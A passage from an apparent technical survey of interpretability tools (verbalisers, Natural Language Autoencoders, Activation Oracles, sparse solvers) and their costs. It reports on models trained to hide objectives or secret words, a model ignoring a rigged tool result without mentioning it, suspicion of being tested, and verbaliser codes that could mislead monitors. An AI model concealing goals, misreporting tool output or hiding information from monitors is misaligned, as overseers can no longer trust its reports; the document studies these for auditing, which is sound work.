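They tested the method on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts that hint at an intermediate concept without naming it. The table gives averages over five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. R-lens is a variant of J-lens that works better on early layers, and Template Lens ranks a fixed list of 38,400 phrases.

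| Method | Concept among the candidates | Concept in the top ten | Top ten, if added to the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |

Most failures thus occur because the right phrase never becomes a candidate, so a better way of proposing phrases would help more than a better way of scoring them. The test is lenient because it counts a success if the concept reaches the top ten at any of several middle layers, but random rankings succeeded less than 0.1% of the time.

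The model sees the text when it proposes phrases, so it could guess a plausible concept without using the activation. Gong and colleagues tested this by keeping the candidates fixed and substituting an activation from a paired prompt about a different concept. The ranking shifted towards that concept, so it does depend on the activation. They also replaced one concept's direction with another's while the model was answering. The answer that fitted the new concept entered the model's top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with under 5% for random directions. A model may solve some of the prompts without representing the expected concept, so failing to find that concept is not always an error.

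In one example, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two similar puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. Although the answers were the same, the ranking favoured "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one.

### Drawing several answers from a trained verbaliser

A trained verbaliser can also use more compute on a single case. Its answers usually differ between samples, so one can draw several and compare them. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured the effect on the secret-word game from the previous section. They drew 20 answers from an oracle, kept the most common one, and used its share of the 20 as a measure of confidence.

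The most common sampled answer was no more accurate than the oracle's single most likely answer, at 40.2% against 41.4% on Qwen3-8B. The difference was also almost zero for the three other oracles. Sampling did give a better estimate of how far to trust the answer. Confidence based on agreement among the samples differed from accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on average, compared with 25.5 when confidence came from the probability of the single answer and 58.2 when the oracle wrote down its own confidence as a number. Ten samples gave most of this benefit. Agreement was less well calibrated on the other oracles at the same sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness), but five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the temperature.

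Accuracy improved when the researchers gave the oracle a list of 20 possible words to score. It rose from 41.4% to 64.6% on Qwen3-8B and more than doubled on two other oracles. Part of the gain comes from the task being easier, since a random guess from the list is right 5% of the time. But even when none of the 20 sampled answers contained the secret word, scoring the list found it about one time in four. In free text, generic words such as "secret" and "password" had displaced the right one. As with Concept Lens, the information was often present but the right candidate was hard to propose, and an investigator looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates to supply.

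Natural Language Autoencoders write longer descriptions, which rarely match word for word, so one has to compare their claims instead. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) sampled four descriptions per activation and defined two success rates. The first is the share of all descriptions that mention the target word, and the second is the share of activations for which at least one description does. If exactly one of the four descriptions of each activation mentions the word, the first rate is 25% and the second is 100%. The second rate is relevant only to an investigator who can recognise the right description among the wrong ones.

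One could use the reconstructor R to choose among several descriptions z of an activation h, keeping the one with the smallest error ‖h − R(z)‖². One could also build a description sentence by sentence, as SALVE does, with this error in place of the training loss. There seems to be no published test of whether either procedure makes descriptions more accurate, and the indirect evidence is mixed. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims raised the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were noisy. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that training for better reconstruction made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details. Choosing the description with the lowest error from many candidates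 might have a similar effect.

Comparing the descriptions of neighbouring tokens has better support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often claims about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so the check requires generating about 5,000 tokens for each final token. The ten descriptions come from the same verbaliser and nearly the same text, so they are not independent evidence and could repeat the same mistake.

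The choice of tokens can matter more than the number of samples. Bazzani and Mossing recovered a Taboo model's secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than elsewhere, as was also the case with Activation Oracles. Random selection can miss a short but important passage. In a test that gives Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. Suspicion of being tested appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's written reasoning, apparently because the sample seldom included the sentence that expressed it.

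*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ranks positions before describing them, using signals such as disagreement between attention heads. One could also describe averages over long stretches first, then examine single tokens within the stretches that look interesting. Since averaging dilutes information held at a single token, the first pass could miss a Taboo word.

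One can also choose a more informative vector. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at the same token and had a verbaliser describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models, although the verbaliser had been trained only to describe single activations of the original model. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model did not need to generate any text.

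### An agent that searches with a verbaliser

Investigating a whole model involves many such choices, including which prompts to try, which tokens to read and which suspicions to follow up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent built on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 make these choices. The agent questions the target model, forms hypotheses, tests them and submits a report. It searches case by case and can use a trained verbaliser as one of its tools.

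The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective to do whatever it believes reward models score highly. Reward models grade a language model's answers during training. Researchers first trained the target on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper that lists 52 biases all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

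Depending on the run, the agent could talk to the target, read descriptions from a Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA), inspect SAE features and search the target's training data. To succeed, the agent had to show in its report that the target had learned of these biases as a known phenomenon, not just list odd behaviours. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that the researchers had checked against 22 reports they graded by hand.

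| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% |
| Pretraining documents only | No benefit, since searching the documents already worked well |
| All training data | More wins |

The percentages come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which calls the game a toy model of misalignment. In a typical win without training data, the agent prompted the target to show one of its odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then read the NLA's descriptions across the response, some of which referred to the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The NLA helped the agent connect the behaviours to their common cause, but did not help it find many more of them.

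The agents' strategy mattered as well as their tools. Agents with only the pretraining documents did better than agents with all the training data, which included the same documents. The latter assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

SAEs did not reliably help in any of the three conditions. They revealed features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. The researchers had trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text without the synthetic documents. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of target, agents had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included those documents. The NLA also had an advantage because its verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from the documents. This advantage is legitimate, since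 an investigator can make such a copy of any model whose weights are available, but it means the experiment did not compare the two kinds of description on equal terms.

The researchers also knew which layer to read. They chose one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An investigator who didn't know which layer to read might have to train NLAs for several.

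With a success rate of 12% to 15% per run, repeating the search could help. If each run succeeded independently with a probability of 13%, ten runs would have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report. The investigator would then have to recognise it among the others, most of which would be wrong.

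## Checking whether an explanation is right

Suppose a language model answers "Spain" to a question about Barcelona, and a verbaliser describes one of its activations as "the city is in Spain". First, we can test whether the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from that description, which is the task the verbaliser was trained on. Second, we can test whether the activation contains the information that the city is in Spain. Third, we can test whether that information caused the answer, so that changing it would change the answer. Passing one test does not imply passing the others, and the easiest test is usually the least informative.

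### Checking that a solver has finished

For a sparse code, anyone can check whether the solver did its job without trusting it or running it again. Let z be the code, r = y − Wz the residual and λ the penalty. The code minimises the L1 objective exactly when

wⱼ · r = λ · sign(zⱼ)  for every direction with a non-zero coefficient

|wⱼ · r| ≤ λ  for every other direction

Once we have the residual r, a single matrix multiplication, Wᵀr, gives all of these scores. The conditions follow from the effect of slightly increasing one coefficient, which lowers the squared-error term at the rate w · r and raises the penalty at the rate λ. For an active direction, the two rates must be equal, or a small change to the coefficient would improve the code. For an inactive direction, w · r must not exceed λ. Because the problem is convex, a code that no small change can improve is optimal.

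In the earlier example with y = (2.2, 1.6) and λ = 0.16, ISTA converged to 0.9 on w₁ and 1.9 on w₃. The residual is (0.16, 0.08), and the three directions score 0.16, 0.08 and 0.16, so the code passes. The tied encoder's code is 2.2 on w₁ and 2.6 on w₃. Its two active directions score −1.56 and −1.32, so it fails.

Real solvers stop a little early, so the scores match only approximately. To find out how much this matters, take any vector u whose dot product with every direction is at most λ in size. The minimum of the objective is then at least

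u · y − ½‖u‖²

The residual is a convenient choice for u once it is rescaled so that its largest score equals λ. For a code with 0.95 on w₁ and 1.9 on w₃, the objective is 0.465 and the lower bound is 0.441, so the code is at most 0.024 worse than the best one. The actual difference is about 0.001. The same calculation gives an upper limit on the amortisation gap of an encoder's code, but this limit can be far above the true gap when the code is poor.

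If the code must be non-negative, the condition for inactive directions becomes w · r ≤ λ. Orthogonal matching pursuit solves a different problem, and the directions it chooses should all have a score of zero. Scores of zero confirm the least-squares fit but not the choice of directions, which has no comparably quick test.

Passing does not prove that a code captures what the activation means. ISTA's wrong code for the activation (1, 1), from the earlier section on solvers, leaves the same residual, (0.16, 0.08), as the correct code above, so it passes with identical scores. Even with a dictionary of random directions, a solver can find codes that pass.

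Shapley values allow only a weaker check of this kind. They must add up to the worth of the full input, but countless wrong sets of scores also add up to it.

### What a good reconstruction establishes

A Natural Language Autoencoder scores a description by how well its reconstructor can use it to rebuild what was described. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, guarantees that a reader will learn the truth. If a verbaliser swapped "reward" and "penalty" in everything it wrote, and its reconstructor swapped them back, every score would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would learn the opposite of the truth. The same problem arises with any reversible change of vocabulary.

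The proof doesn't show that training produces such pairs, so good scores could still go with true descriptions in practice. But one experiment suggests that scores and truth are only weakly linked. Denamganaï reports that Michael Zhang and Alex Turner began a verbaliser's training with implausible descriptions, and it still reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a standard one. Of its claims, 0.7% were judged plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard verbaliser.

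Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The reconstructor therefore doesn't seem to depend on odd word choices or paragraph order. Removing contradictions or condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but these changes also delete information.

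This is good evidence that the wording doesn't contain a code, but the claims themselves could still serve as one. If "the text mentions a king" had come to stand for something unrelated, a French translation would preserve the false claim, and the reconstructor could still use it.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested for such codes with an independent reconstructor that had never trained on the verbaliser's output. The texts came from templates, so the true content was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser came to write false statements that the original reconstructor relied on. The share of false statements that affected the reconstruction was 53% to 89% with the original reconstructor and 8% to 23% with the independent one. True statements kept their effect, so the independent reconstructor was not simply worse. The overall score fell by 0.17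 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Those numbers come from small synthetic problems. The evidence on released verbalisers is mixed. Denamganaï used reconstructors to judge which of several accounts of a conversation best matched a description. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from a different model did no worse than the verbaliser's own partner. For Gemma-3-12B, the partner did better on some of the tests, which suggests that the verbaliser and its partner share a partly private code.

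### How often descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and check the claims about the input text in the verbaliser's descriptions. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat through training even as reconstruction improved. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For example, the verbaliser's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

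Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, while the reconstructor gives only weak evidence about whether a single claim is true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted false claims, the reconstruction got worse by more if the claim was on the right subject than if it was irrelevant. The reconstructor seems to respond to how close a claim is to the subject as well as to whether it is true.

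Dingeto replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims by the released Qwen verbaliser noticeably affected the reconstruction when replaced. The true figure is probably higher, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Many details may also be missing from the activation, since a probe recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject.

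*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* found a less favourable effect of training. In new training runs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The table gives the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support. The paper proposes Flow-NLA as a remedy.

| Target model | Released verbaliser | New run, standard method | Flow-NLA |
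|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | – | – |

One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen verbaliser correctly reported that the text ended with someone's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

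These percentages can include true statements, because a correct statement about what the model expects next counts as unsupported if the text does not imply it. Despite the errors, the descriptions were useful enough that a language model reading only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 95% of the time. The disagreement about training may come from the different target models and judges, so anyone training a verbaliser should measure the trend rather than assume it is flat.

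Flow-NLA rewards partial but correct information by giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "north or south" rules out half the possibilities, but it does not help an ordinary reconstructor, because the average of north and south is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. The description does help a reconstructor that starts from a noisy copy. Flow-NLA still does not reward truth directly, and most claims remained unsupported.

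### Can a reader tell true from false?

An auditor might accept some invented details if the descriptions still helped separate a true account from a false one. Denamganaï tested whether they did, using about 95 conversations for each of two target models. For each conversation, a language model wrote one true account and eight fluent false ones that changed one or two facts. Another model then tried to pick out the true account using a description of an activation. A gain of 0% means the description helped no more than one from an unrelated conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking.

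The gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript in place of the description, it was 92% to 100%, and with an Activation Oracle's answer it was only 19%. Descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, so they kept the conversation's subject but lost most of the details.

When a fact can be determined from the transcript, a description can't add anything to it, so a description's value has to come from facts about the model's own processing. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, and established the truth by rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe found this information in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a model reading them recovered little of the information.

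A probe can therefore be a better check than a second reading of the text. Dingeto trained the target model itself to keep chosen content readable by a linear probe. On Pythia-160M, such a probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time with this training and 82% without it. When an attacker inserted lies chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the figures were 95% with the training and 51% without it, where 50% is chance. The method covers only content chosen in advance, and it can't help someone auditing a finished model because it requires further training of that model.

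### Blind spots and confidence in oracles

Activation Oracles have no reconstructor, so their answers lack even that weak check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested oracles in the secret-word game, with Qwen3-8B and five secret words, and found that training an oracle on activations from the model under investigation made it less accurate. When this target model gave hints about its word, an oracle trained on the original model named the word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so in 71% of cases, and oracles trained on the target itself in only 35%.

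A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracles, and removing their fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 restored much of the lost ability, so the information was reaching the oracles without getting into their answers. Perhaps they learned to ignore a signal that was always present in training and never helped them answer the questions. The differences were smaller when the target refused to discuss its secret, and the result comes from one small model. Still, it is a good reason to audit a fine-tuned model with an oracle trained on the original.

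An oracle's stated confidence doesn't reveal such failures either. Torrielli and colleagues show two of an oracle's answers about a model hiding the word "blue", one right and one wrong. The stated confidence was 100% for both, but 75% of repeated samples agreed with the right answer and only 10% with the wrong one. One of the four oracles output "100" almost every time, and another's stated confidence was higher on average when its answer was wrong.

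The oracle's uncertainty can be partly recovered by comparing the probabilities it assigns to five labels, from "very low" to "very high", instead of having it write a number. With this method, correct answers received higher confidence than wrong ones in 64% to 81% of pairs, depending on the oracle, compared with 40% to 53% for written numbers. Scoring a list of candidate words raised the share to between 92% and 96%. But even well-calibrated confidence on secret words may not carry over to questions about motives, where there are no known answers to check against.

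### Answers that only restate the text

Text inversion is harder to spot than a false claim, because answers based on a reconstruction of the input may well be true. But a reader could learn the same things from the transcript. Bauer and colleagues note that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* directly tests whether explanations draw on a model's activations or only on the text it reads. It fine-tuned three copies of each of four base models, with each copy hiding one word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The copies then received identical prompts containing none of these words. Verbalisers trained only on the original models named a copy's own hidden word at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another copy's word at 2.8% at most. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

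This shows that verbalisers can go beyond the text, but any particular answer may still come from the text alone. To check an answer, one can give a language model the same question and the transcript without the activation. If the model reaches the same answer, the verbaliser has added little evidence.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

A description may correctly identify an activation and still misstate what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that a verbaliser describes as the model deciding to soften bad news. The words identify the state and may be enough for the reconstructor to recover it, but the decision is a claim about the state's role. Replacing that claim with a false one changes the reconstruction score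 only as far as the new wording moves the reconstructed vector, so a false role with similar wording can score just as well.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial reply, because they also tested descriptions by editing them. If z is the original description, z′ the edited one and R the reconstructor, they compute Δ = R(z′) − R(z) and add it to the target model's activation h:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

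where α sets the strength. In one test, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions, and adding the resulting vector at one token, produced odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit mentioned no particular number, so it did not simply promote a word in the answer. The original behaviour was fragile, however, and varied with small details of the prompt.

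Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the state to the choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. It could instead represent the instructions or be a tendency towards certain outputs. They raise the same objection to the evidence that Opus 4.6 privately suspects it is being tested. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and steering the model towards or away from that suspicion changed the measure as expected. Making prompts more realistic never increased the measure. A state that merely represented how artificial a prompt looked could produce much the same pattern.

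This objection is a sound warning against treating reconstruction as proof. It has less force once someone has tested a description by intervention, because an auditor can often act on a correct prediction without deciding whether to call the state a belief. The objection matters most for hidden motives, where different accounts predict the same behaviour in every available test.

### The misreported tool result

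Before the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors noticed that the model sometimes ignored the output of a tool. In one case, a user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

In this transcript, the model might have misread the tool's output, deliberately misreported it, or used an answer it had already worked out. The verbaliser's descriptions favoured the last explanation, suggesting that the model had computed 491 while reading the problem and later returned to it. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

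The researchers then tested the suggestion with an attribution graph. A feature for "ends with 91" was active across the original problem, before the tool ran, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the earlier one contributed more. This supported the explanation that the model used an answer it had computed before the tool ran. It also counted against the explanation that the model simply misread the tool's output, since the model had represented the 92.

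The graph did not test the claim about deception. An attribution graph is also an estimate, and the published account of this case includes no intervention on these features. A stronger test would be to suppress the "ends with 91" feature and check whether the answer becomes 492. Another would be to give the model a harder problem that it cannot solve without the tool. If the model ignores the tool because it already has an answer, it should report the tool's result on the harder problem.

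### From a description to a tested explanation

The case suggests a procedure for using quick explanations without relying on them:

1. Describe several neighbouring tokens and keep the themes that recur. Discard whatever the transcript contradicts.
2. Write down at least one rival explanation and find a result on which the two differ. "It precomputed the answer" and "it misread the tool" differ on whether 92 is represented at all.
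3. Give the transcript alone to another model, to find out whether the description adds anything.
4. Edit the claim in the description and run the reconstructor on both versions. If the output hardly changes, the reconstruction score gives that claim no support.
5. Intervene on the target model by steering, patching or suppressing a feature, and compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same length. State the expected result beforehand.
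6. Repeat the intervention on new prompts.

To test claims about what a state does, Šekrst and Geld recommend the edit in step 4 followed by steering, which takes few resources. They also recommend reporting these claims separately from claims that only identify the state, and labelling the former as hypotheses until they pass.

A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to change the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", steering worked about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer already known to hold the plan. Researchers should therefore try other layers and tokens before rejecting an explanation.

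An audit can produce thousands of explanations, too many to test each one this way, but testing a random sample gives an estimate of how many are wrong. If 30 randomly chosen explanations all pass, the failure rate is probably below 10%, since at a 10% failure rate all 30 would pass only about 4% of the time. The estimate applies only to the kind of input sampled, so other kinds need their own samples.

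## Working out which approach costs less

The cheaper approach depends mainly on how many cases one has to explain. Let s be the cost of solving one case with a solver or a search, a the cost of one prediction by a trained interpreter, and T the cost of training that interpreter. For N cases, the per-case method costs sN and the trained one costs T + aN. The two totals are equal when

N = T / (s − a)

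Each prediction saves s − a, so it takes T/(s − a) predictions to make up for T. Training uses fewer resources overall for any larger number of cases, but if a prediction uses as many resources as a solve, training never saves anything. T, s and a must be in the same unit, such as seconds on one type of GPU, or money if the work runs on different hardware. Work that both methods share, such as running the target model to obtain the activations, cancels in s − a.

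The formula assumes that both methods give good enough answers. If a share q of the predictions fail a check and the solver has to redo them, the average compute per case is a + qs, and the break-even point rises to T / ((1 − q)s − a). When predictions take almost no compute, redoing a quarter of them raises the break-even point by a third.

T is easy to underestimate. It includes collecting the training data, which means running the target model on a large body of text and often paying for labels. It also includes trial runs and failures. To choose the constant that scales an activation before it enters the verbaliser, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned at several values, once with correct labels and once with random ones. Some of their early reinforcement learning runs also ended in garbled text. A change to the target model may require retraining, which incurs T again, and only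 the cases that arise before the next change count towards recovering it.

N is often unknown in advance. A safe rule is to start with the per-case method and train an interpreter only once the difference between the methods, s − a per case, adds up to T. If the work ends before that, the per-case method gave the lower total. If it continues, the total is 2T + aN, compared with T + aN for training at the start. The rule's total is therefore never more than twice the lowest possible.

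### An encoder against a sparse solver

Mendoza-Smith timed an SAE encoder and orthogonal matching pursuit on the same A10G, a mid-range data-centre GPU. The activations came from Pythia-70M and had 512 numbers each. The dictionary had 4,096 directions with seven non-zero entries each, and every code used 64 of them. The encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens per second and the solver about 13,000. That makes a about 0.6 microseconds and s about 76.9, a saving of 76.4 microseconds per token. For one GPU-hour of training, or 3,600 seconds,

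N = 3,600 / 0.0000764 ≈ 47 million tokens

The encoder must process about 47 million tokens to make up for each GPU-hour spent training it. This is almost exactly the number of tokens the solver can process in an hour, because the encoder's own running time, a, is negligible. When a is this small, multiplying the training time by the solver's speed gives the approximate break-even number of tokens.

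The calculation leaves out the compute used to train the dictionary, because both methods use the same one. This SAE has a tied encoder, which takes almost no extra compute to train, so it uses less total compute than the solver from practically the first token. The reason to run the solver here is its better reconstruction. The figure of 47 million is relevant to someone who already has a dictionary, perhaps from classical sparse coding, and is considering training a separate encoder for it.

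The solver can also run faster if it adds several directions per round instead of one. The table gives the results for the same dictionary. The relative error is the length of the residual divided by the length of the activation.

| Method | Relative error | Tokens per second | Break-even per GPU-hour of encoder training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.570 | 1,798,710 | – |
| Solver, 64 directions per round | 0.546 | 689,364 | 4.0 billion tokens |
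| Solver, 16 per round | 0.489 | 214,774 | 880 million |
| Solver, 4 per round | 0.465 | 53,924 | 200 million |
| Solver, 1 per round | 0.458 | 13,305 | 48 million |

(The last row differs slightly from 47 million because it uses unrounded speeds.) Adding four directions per round gives nearly the full accuracy in a quarter of the time. Comparing the encoder only with the slowest setting therefore makes training look more worthwhile than it is.

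The type of dictionary matters even more. With an ordinary dense dictionary of the same size, the encoder processed 2.25 million tokens per second and the solver only 207. At those speeds, using the encoder on about 745,000 tokens saves enough time to offset one GPU-hour of training it. The solver is slower with a dense dictionary partly because scoring each direction takes far more multiplications. It also ran in smaller batches because larger ones did not fit in the GPU's memory.

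How efficiently the solver is coded has a similarly large effect. On a single processor thread, a plain version handled 3.19 tokens per second with the sparse dictionary. A version that exploited the zeros and updated its least-squares fit instead of recomputing it handled 224, with the same error. An hour spent training an encoder on that processor would be recovered after 11,500 tokens compared with the plain version, and after 810,000 compared with the faster one. It is therefore worth optimising the solver before using its speed to justify training an encoder.

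These ratios overstate the difference in total computing time, because running the target model also takes time. Mendoza-Smith collected 210,000 activations in about 40 seconds on an A100, a faster GPU. At the measured speeds, the encoder would need about 0.1 seconds to process them. The solver would need about 16 seconds with the sparse dictionary, less than collecting the activations took, and about 17 minutes with the dense one.

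### Building a dictionary from stored activations

Training the dictionary often takes the most compute. SAEs typically train on activations from hundreds of millions or billions of tokens, and they can be larger than the target model. The largest public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have almost 5 billion parameters, while the model has about 2 billion.

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, avoid this expense by using stored activations as the dictionary. Their method goes through a set of activations and adds each one that the existing dictionary cannot reconstruct well enough:

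```
build_ITDA(activations, k, τ):
    W = some common activations, scaled to length one
    for each activation y:
        z = matching_pursuit(y, W, k)
        if ‖y − W z‖² > τ:
            add y / ‖y‖ to W
    remove duplicates from W
    return W
```

Suppose the dictionary contains only the direction (1, 0), with k = 1 and a threshold τ = 0.1. The activation (2, 0.1) leaves an error of 0.01, which is below τ, so the method does not add it. The activation (1, 1) leaves an error of 1, so the method normalises it and adds it as a new direction, (0.71, 0.71). A lower τ gives a larger dictionary and better reconstruction. The method uses no gradient descent. It also has no encoder, so explaining a new activation always requires running matching pursuit.

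Leask and colleagues report that an ITDA needs 1% of the training time and data that an SAE needs. The figure for data fits their tests, in which ITDAs used 1.2 million tokens and SAEs used hundreds of millions. The figure for time seems somewhat optimistic. On GPT-2 Small, an ITDA took eight minutes on average, which is 1.7% to 6.7% of the two to eight hours that SAEs took, depending on the size of their dictionary.

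The method needs so little compute that a single consumer GPU was enough to build dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. At the time, the largest model with public SAEs had 27 billion parameters. Each dictionary used a million activations, which had to be collected separately because the Llama models would not fit on that GPU. Collecting activations takes more compute as the target model gets larger, which favours a method that needs a hundredth of the data.

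The saving usually comes with some loss of quality. ITDAs generally recovered more of the loss than the original ReLU SAEs on two Pythia models, but less than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B they did substantially worse than SAEs. Leask and colleagues did not run the standard benchmark on the two large Llama models because collecting the activations would have cost too much. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the evidence is three hand-picked directions, which respond to the word "How", to expressions of surprise and to offers of help with homework.

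Each ITDA direction is already labelled with the text and token that its activation came from. These labels can be misleading, though. The label of the homework direction highlights the word "a" in a text about homework help, but doesn't show whether the word or the subject matters. SAE directions have no such labels, so using one takes the extra work of interpreting it from examples.

An ITDA moves computation from training to use, so an SAE can still take less compute in the long run. If the eight minutes on GPT-2 Small covered about a million tokens, the solver handled roughly 2,000 tokens per second. At that rate, an SAE would make up for its extra two to eight hours of training after roughly 14 to 59 million tokens, or somewhat later if we include the time needed to collect more activations. This is a rough estimate, because the solver slows down as the dictionary grows. It suggests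 that an ITDA suits a study of a few million tokens, or a model for which nobody has the compute to train an SAE. Leask and colleagues do not recommend replacing SAEs where public ones exist.

### A verbaliser against a search

Verbalisers take much more compute to train than SAE encoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for a Natural Language Autoencoder on Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71.

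No one has published the cost of a search that produces descriptions of the same quality. As an assumption, suppose that it takes 60 GPU-seconds more per activation than the verbaliser does. Then

N = 576 × 3,600 / 60 ≈ 34,600 activations

The break-even point depends on the assumed search time. If the search took ten seconds longer per activation than the verbaliser, the break-even point would be about 207,000 activations, and if it took ten minutes longer, about 3,500. Concept Lens, which ranks phrases instead of writing descriptions, takes about four seconds per query on a model of similar size. Even if the verbaliser's descriptions took no time to generate, its training would break even against Concept Lens only after about 518,000 activations. Someone who needs only a ranked list of phrases therefore has little financial reason to train a verbaliser.

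The 576 GPU-hours also exclude the warm start, but stopping the reinforcement learning early would reduce the total. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The last doubling takes 288 GPU-hours, half of the total. Without it, the break-even point falls to about 17,300 activations.

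Running a verbaliser also takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimate that each description runs to about 500 output tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million. They consider this impractical for longer transcripts. The verbalisers they released for open models, including Gemma-3-27B, write shorter descriptions. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, these average 130 tokens and never exceed 150, which reduces the total for that transcript to 1.3 million.

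Describing only some of the tokens saves more. The same paper compared ways of choosing them on four datasets, two with prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in the input) and two with models that lie or conceal something. An audit of a transcript succeeded if at least one description mentioned the threat. The best simple method was a logistic regression on a token's position and its role in the conversation, such as whether it belonged to the user's message. It chooses tokens without running the target model. The table gives the success rate from describing 5% of the tokens, as a share of the rate from describing all of them.

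| Dataset | Chosen by role and position | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 99.5% | 76.1% |
| Tensor Trust (prompt injection) | 100% | 100% |
| Taboo models | 95.8% | 59.4% |
| Liars' Bench | 81.3% | not reported |

Requiring three relevant descriptions instead of one lowered the figure for the Taboo models to 56.8%, so looking for repeated claims, as the previous section recommends, takes a larger budget. The transcripts were also short, with median lengths between 74 and 264 tokens, and the method may work less well on long ones. The regression also needs training, which for the Taboo models used roughly 4,000 to 7,000 judged descriptions per target model.

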